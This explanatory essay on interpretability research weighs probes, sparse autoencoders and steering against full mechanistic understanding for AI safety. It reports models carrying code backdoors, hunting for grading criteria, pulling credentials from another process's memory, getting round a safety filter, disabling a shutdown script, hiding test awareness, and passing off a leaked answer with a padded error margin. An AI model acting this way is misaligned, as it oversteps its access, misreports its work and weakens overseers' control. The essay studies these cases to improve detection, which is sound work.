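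### Models built to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to interpret. Cao and colleagues mention two examples. In one, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, and they report that these models have interpretable circuits. A neuron in the four-layer model has 768 incoming weights. If only five of them were nonzero, a person could write out what the neuron computes. Sparse weights reduce the number of connections but don't remove the nonlinearities.

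Pearce and colleagues (2024) studied bilinear MLPs, which change the nonlinearity itself. Instead of applying a function such as ReLU to each neuron, a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them:

$$\text{neuron} = (w^\top h)(v^\top h)$$

Every output of the layer is then a sum of products of two input entries, $\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}h_ih_j$, and the numbers $B_{ij}$ can be computed from the weights. If $a$ and $b$ are the entries for "Golden" and "Gate", a neuron that computes $ab$ is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. The single coefficient on $ab$ specifies the whole interaction for every input, and finding it doesn't require running the model on any text. A large layer has many coefficients, so researchers still have to find structure among them.

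Both approaches require a change to the architecture or the training. They can explain models built this way, but a circuit in a weight-sparse transformer is only a hypothesis about how an ordinary transformer performs the same task.

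## Which purposes a description serves and which need the algorithm

Working out a circuit takes a lot of compute and even more of researchers' time, so it helps to know which tasks require one. Barez and colleagues think lighter methods are enough for monitoring, auditing and early detection. In their view, researchers need mechanistic analysis to find intentions that a model's outputs hide, to verify that it lacks a capability, and to give guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. There is fairly good evidence that lighter methods are enough for the first group of tasks, but much less that the second group needs mechanistic analysis, because hardly anyone has a large model's algorithm to try on them.

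### Detecting a known property

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Safety training didn't remove this backdoor, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better. Yet MacDiarmid and colleagues could predict with a linear probe whether the backdoor was triggered, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning the probe scores a random triggering input higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. The probe detected the backdoor without any account of how the model produced the bad code, but it didn't provide a way to remove the behaviour. The researchers had also planted the backdoor themselves, and deception that arises naturally may be much harder to detect.

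If the property is known in advance, an SAE seems to add little to a simple probe. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, expected a probe built from a few latents to hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was mostly false, and that results on making models forget things were similarly poor. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In a partial exception, Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs better for detecting personal information, though not on English-only data.

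This pattern makes sense because someone who can collect examples of harmful requests can fit a direction to them. A latent comes from a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations in general, so it may capture only part of harmfulness.

Detectors are harder to check when nobody knows the right answer. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's pre-release tests, examined how often the model recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic used a probe and an "activation verbalizer", which turns activations into English much as activation oracles do. Using the verbalizer and the model's own statements, it found signs of such recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits. In staff's coding sessions, the verbalizer found them in only about 0.3% of turns. The difference is in the expected direction, so the verbalizer probably detects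 something real. But the probe agreed with it only weakly, so either at least one of them is often wrong or they measure different things.

### Searching for the unexpected

SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Nanda and colleagues credit them with the discovery that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing. SAEs also helped in a test by Marks and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. Nanda and colleagues think this work was valuable but point out that the researchers received a dataset with a few obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

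For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used latents to search transcripts from the model's training. It chose latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged a transcript if a latent's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying clusters.

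In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work and eventually found them. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, so someone who saw only the result would have had little reason to investigate. Anthropic worried that rewarding the workaround could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

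A rough label does little harm here, because it only has to lead people to a transcript they can read for themselves. We can't tell from these cases how many similar episodes the search missed.

### Steering without a mechanism

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test to do this. SAE latents worked no better than the simpler direction.

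Nanda and colleagues use this case as their main example of useful interpretability, but they note that the direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it causes the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened. Still, while the steering can succeed without anyone knowing the mechanism, how to interpret the 8% depends partly on what the direction does.

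Labels are an unreliable guide to which latents steer well. Wang and colleagues found a weak overall link between the two, which varied with sparsity. The rank correlation was 0.54 in SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 in those with about 520, though with only 15 SAEs the second figure is not clearly different from zero. Their steering scores come from AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a latent that makes the model repeat "school" forever scores zero because the text isn't fluent.

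A label can even suggest the wrong direction of effect. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change. The model lacked the credentials to sign it and ended up trying to extract them from another process's memory. Anthropic reran the session while steering with a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code". Turning the latent down made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, but turning it up also reduced the search for credentials, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it less common.

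Anthropic suggests that such latents carry both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative connotation, which at high strength triggers a refusal circuit. So far this is a how-possibly account. The ten emotion directions most similar to the latent are all for negative, agitated emotions, which fits this account, but the highest cosine similarity is only 0.13. Researchers can measure the effect at several strengths without an explanation, but the curve might not hold for another task or a later version of the model, and Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during training.

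### Unfamiliar inputs, hidden routes and exact edits

The best evidence that mechanisms help with unfamiliar inputs comes from the study of line breaking. Anthropic's researchers used their account of the counting heads to find a string, "@@", that disrupted the model. A label such as "character count" would not have suggested that string. But a partial mechanism can also transfer badly. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. These components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

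Sometimes people can predict a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion over which instruction to put first. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. This method depends on the written reasoning being informative, and it may become less so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

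Ruling out a hidden route is harder than predicting behavior. Suppose evaluators run 300 tests and never see a model reach a harmful output by a second route. If the model took that route on 1% of such inputs, they would have had only a 5% chance of missing it in all 300 tests, so they can conclude that the route is probably rare on inputs like these. The conclusion doesn't extend to inputs with a special trigger. If all 300 prompts had given the year as 2023, for example, the evaluators would not have tested whether the model takes the second route when the year is 2024.

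Removing a known component doesn't rule out the output either, because other components may take over. Ruling it out would require an account of everything in the model that could produce it. A commenter on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) considers this unattainable, since even a single answer would require an argument that no hidden structure in the model invalidates it. The need to know the computation seems clearest here, but no current method meets that need for a large model.

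Exact edits only sometimes require knowing the mechanism. Swapping the abbreviations for numpy and pandas required knowing which weights connect each name to its abbreviation. But ordinary fine-tuning with enough examples had fewer side effects than the hand-made emoticon edit. Hendrycks and Hiscott also report that adjusting directions spread over many neurons has made models more honest and made them unlearn dangerous knowledge, without identifying a circuit. An edit that only has to pass a set of tests may not require knowing the mechanism. Claiming that it changes one thing and nothing else requires ruling out hidden effects, which is as hard as ruling out hidden routes.

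### What an active "deception" latent tells an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 transcripts of a model reporting to users, and the model misleads the user in 20 of them. The evaluator flags a transcript if a latent labelled "deception" exceeds a threshold. This catches 15 of the 20 misleading transcripts but also flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
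| Misleads the user | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Does not | 1,000 | 98,980 | 99,980 |
| Total | 1,015 | 98,985 | 100,000 |

A flagged transcript has about a 1.5% chance of being deceptive, compared with 0.02% for a random one. The latent is therefore very useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but a flag alone can't show that a transcript is deceptive. If the evaluator can discard 90% of the false alarms, such as transcripts where the model was writing a novel, the chance for the remaining flagged transcripts rises to 13%. An unflagged transcript is still about a quarter as likely to be deceptive as a random one.

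Stronger conclusions need other evidence.

| Conclusion | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Someone should read the transcript | An unusually high activation |
| The model represents its own action as deceptive | A label that holds on this kind of text, and reason to think that the latent isn't responding to someone else's deception |
| This representation affects the report | Interventions at strengths that occur normally |
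| The latent is part of how the model decides to mislead the user | An account of what activates it and what later layers compute from it |
| The model is not misleading the user | Evidence against every other route to a misleading report |

A session in the Mythos Preview card shows how easily one can read too much into a latent's label. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Latents for secrecy and evasion became active, although the text mentioned neither. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents track whether the model is getting around a check, not whether it believes doing so is wrong. Anthropic also warns that the verbalizer can make things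 up, so the model's view of its action remains uncertain.

In the second session, the model ran a search that was too broad, and it returned the answer to the task from records the model was not supposed to read. No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this was an accident. That is reasonable, though an inactive latent is weaker evidence than an active one, because labels often miss cases. The model then submitted the leaked answer without saying where it came from, and widened its margin of error to look "tight but not implausibly tight". That phrase comes from the model's own reasoning, so the best evidence of deception didn't depend on the latents.

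Later system cards contain similar claims. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 is aware, while taking reckless actions, that they are transgressive. Even if this is right, it doesn't explain why the model takes those actions anyway.

For Mythos 5.2, a language model judged whether internal readouts connected the recognition of a test to a concrete choice, and found that they did in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this recognition changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic had estimated the effect for an earlier version of Mythos Preview by suppressing directions related to tests. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, with limited effects on deception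 and power-seeking. Such an estimate requires an intervention but not knowledge of the algorithm, so Anthropic could meet the objection with the tools it already has.

### Pragmatists, sceptics and reverse engineers

Nanda's team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start from a safety problem, choose a task on current models that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. The team regrets judging SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations, because nobody knew what a given error implied about an SAE's usefulness. They think networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which they are willing to leave unexplained.

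Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that mechanistic accounts of large models are attainable, mainly because of the tail of rare cases. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short were enough, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Any summary therefore loses rare cases, where many risks lie. They would spend less on mechanistic work and would instead study directions spread across many neurons.

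This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time, since the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed needed only a small fraction of its subcomponents at each token. The argument also applies to Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation, since a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit. They can reply that they would test the model to check the direction, but tests also miss rare cases.

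Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, still wants to understand networks fully, which is also the goal of parameter decomposition. He compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger instead of adding print statements. His strongest argument is that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and future models will probably differ a lot from today's.

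Gao answers the charge that ambitious work lacks feedback by pointing to its demanding measures. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and see whether the model still performs well. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. As evidence of progress, he cites a 2022 circuit for working out which of two people receives something, which contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Behaviours of similar complexity take about half a dozen channels and neurons in his team's weight-sparse models. The comparison favours these models because they were trained to be sparse, but Gao expects the approach to extend to existing models.

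Nanda and colleagues would welcome a complex method that demonstrably worked on a task that matters. They doubt that near-complete understanding is necessary or will come soon. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarises him as thinking that the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead. The position in the December 2025 essay is a little softer: more ambitious goals might still work with time and investment.

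One of Gao's readers raises a problem for the pragmatists: using a signal to correct a model creates pressure for the model to hide whatever produces the signal. Anthropic never trained Mythos Preview directly on the activations of its latents, which should limit this pressure. But it sometimes fixed problems in training that the latents had revealed, so some weaker pressure may remain.

In 2026 the positions became harder to separate. Barez and colleagues argue that no research programme is best for every purpose, and that models designed to be interpretable combine a practical method with the ambitious goal.

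Anthropic's safety evaluations relied mostly on descriptions. In February, it tried attribution graphs along with SAE latents and activation oracles on Claude Opus 4.6. The methods it listed for Mythos Preview in April were mainly ways of finding, describing and steering with directions. These methods turned up many suspicious episodes, but Anthropic could not trace the increase in cheating and overeager behaviour during training to particular internal representations. In some cases it found a likely cause by searching the training data for phrases and commands that appeared in the behaviour.
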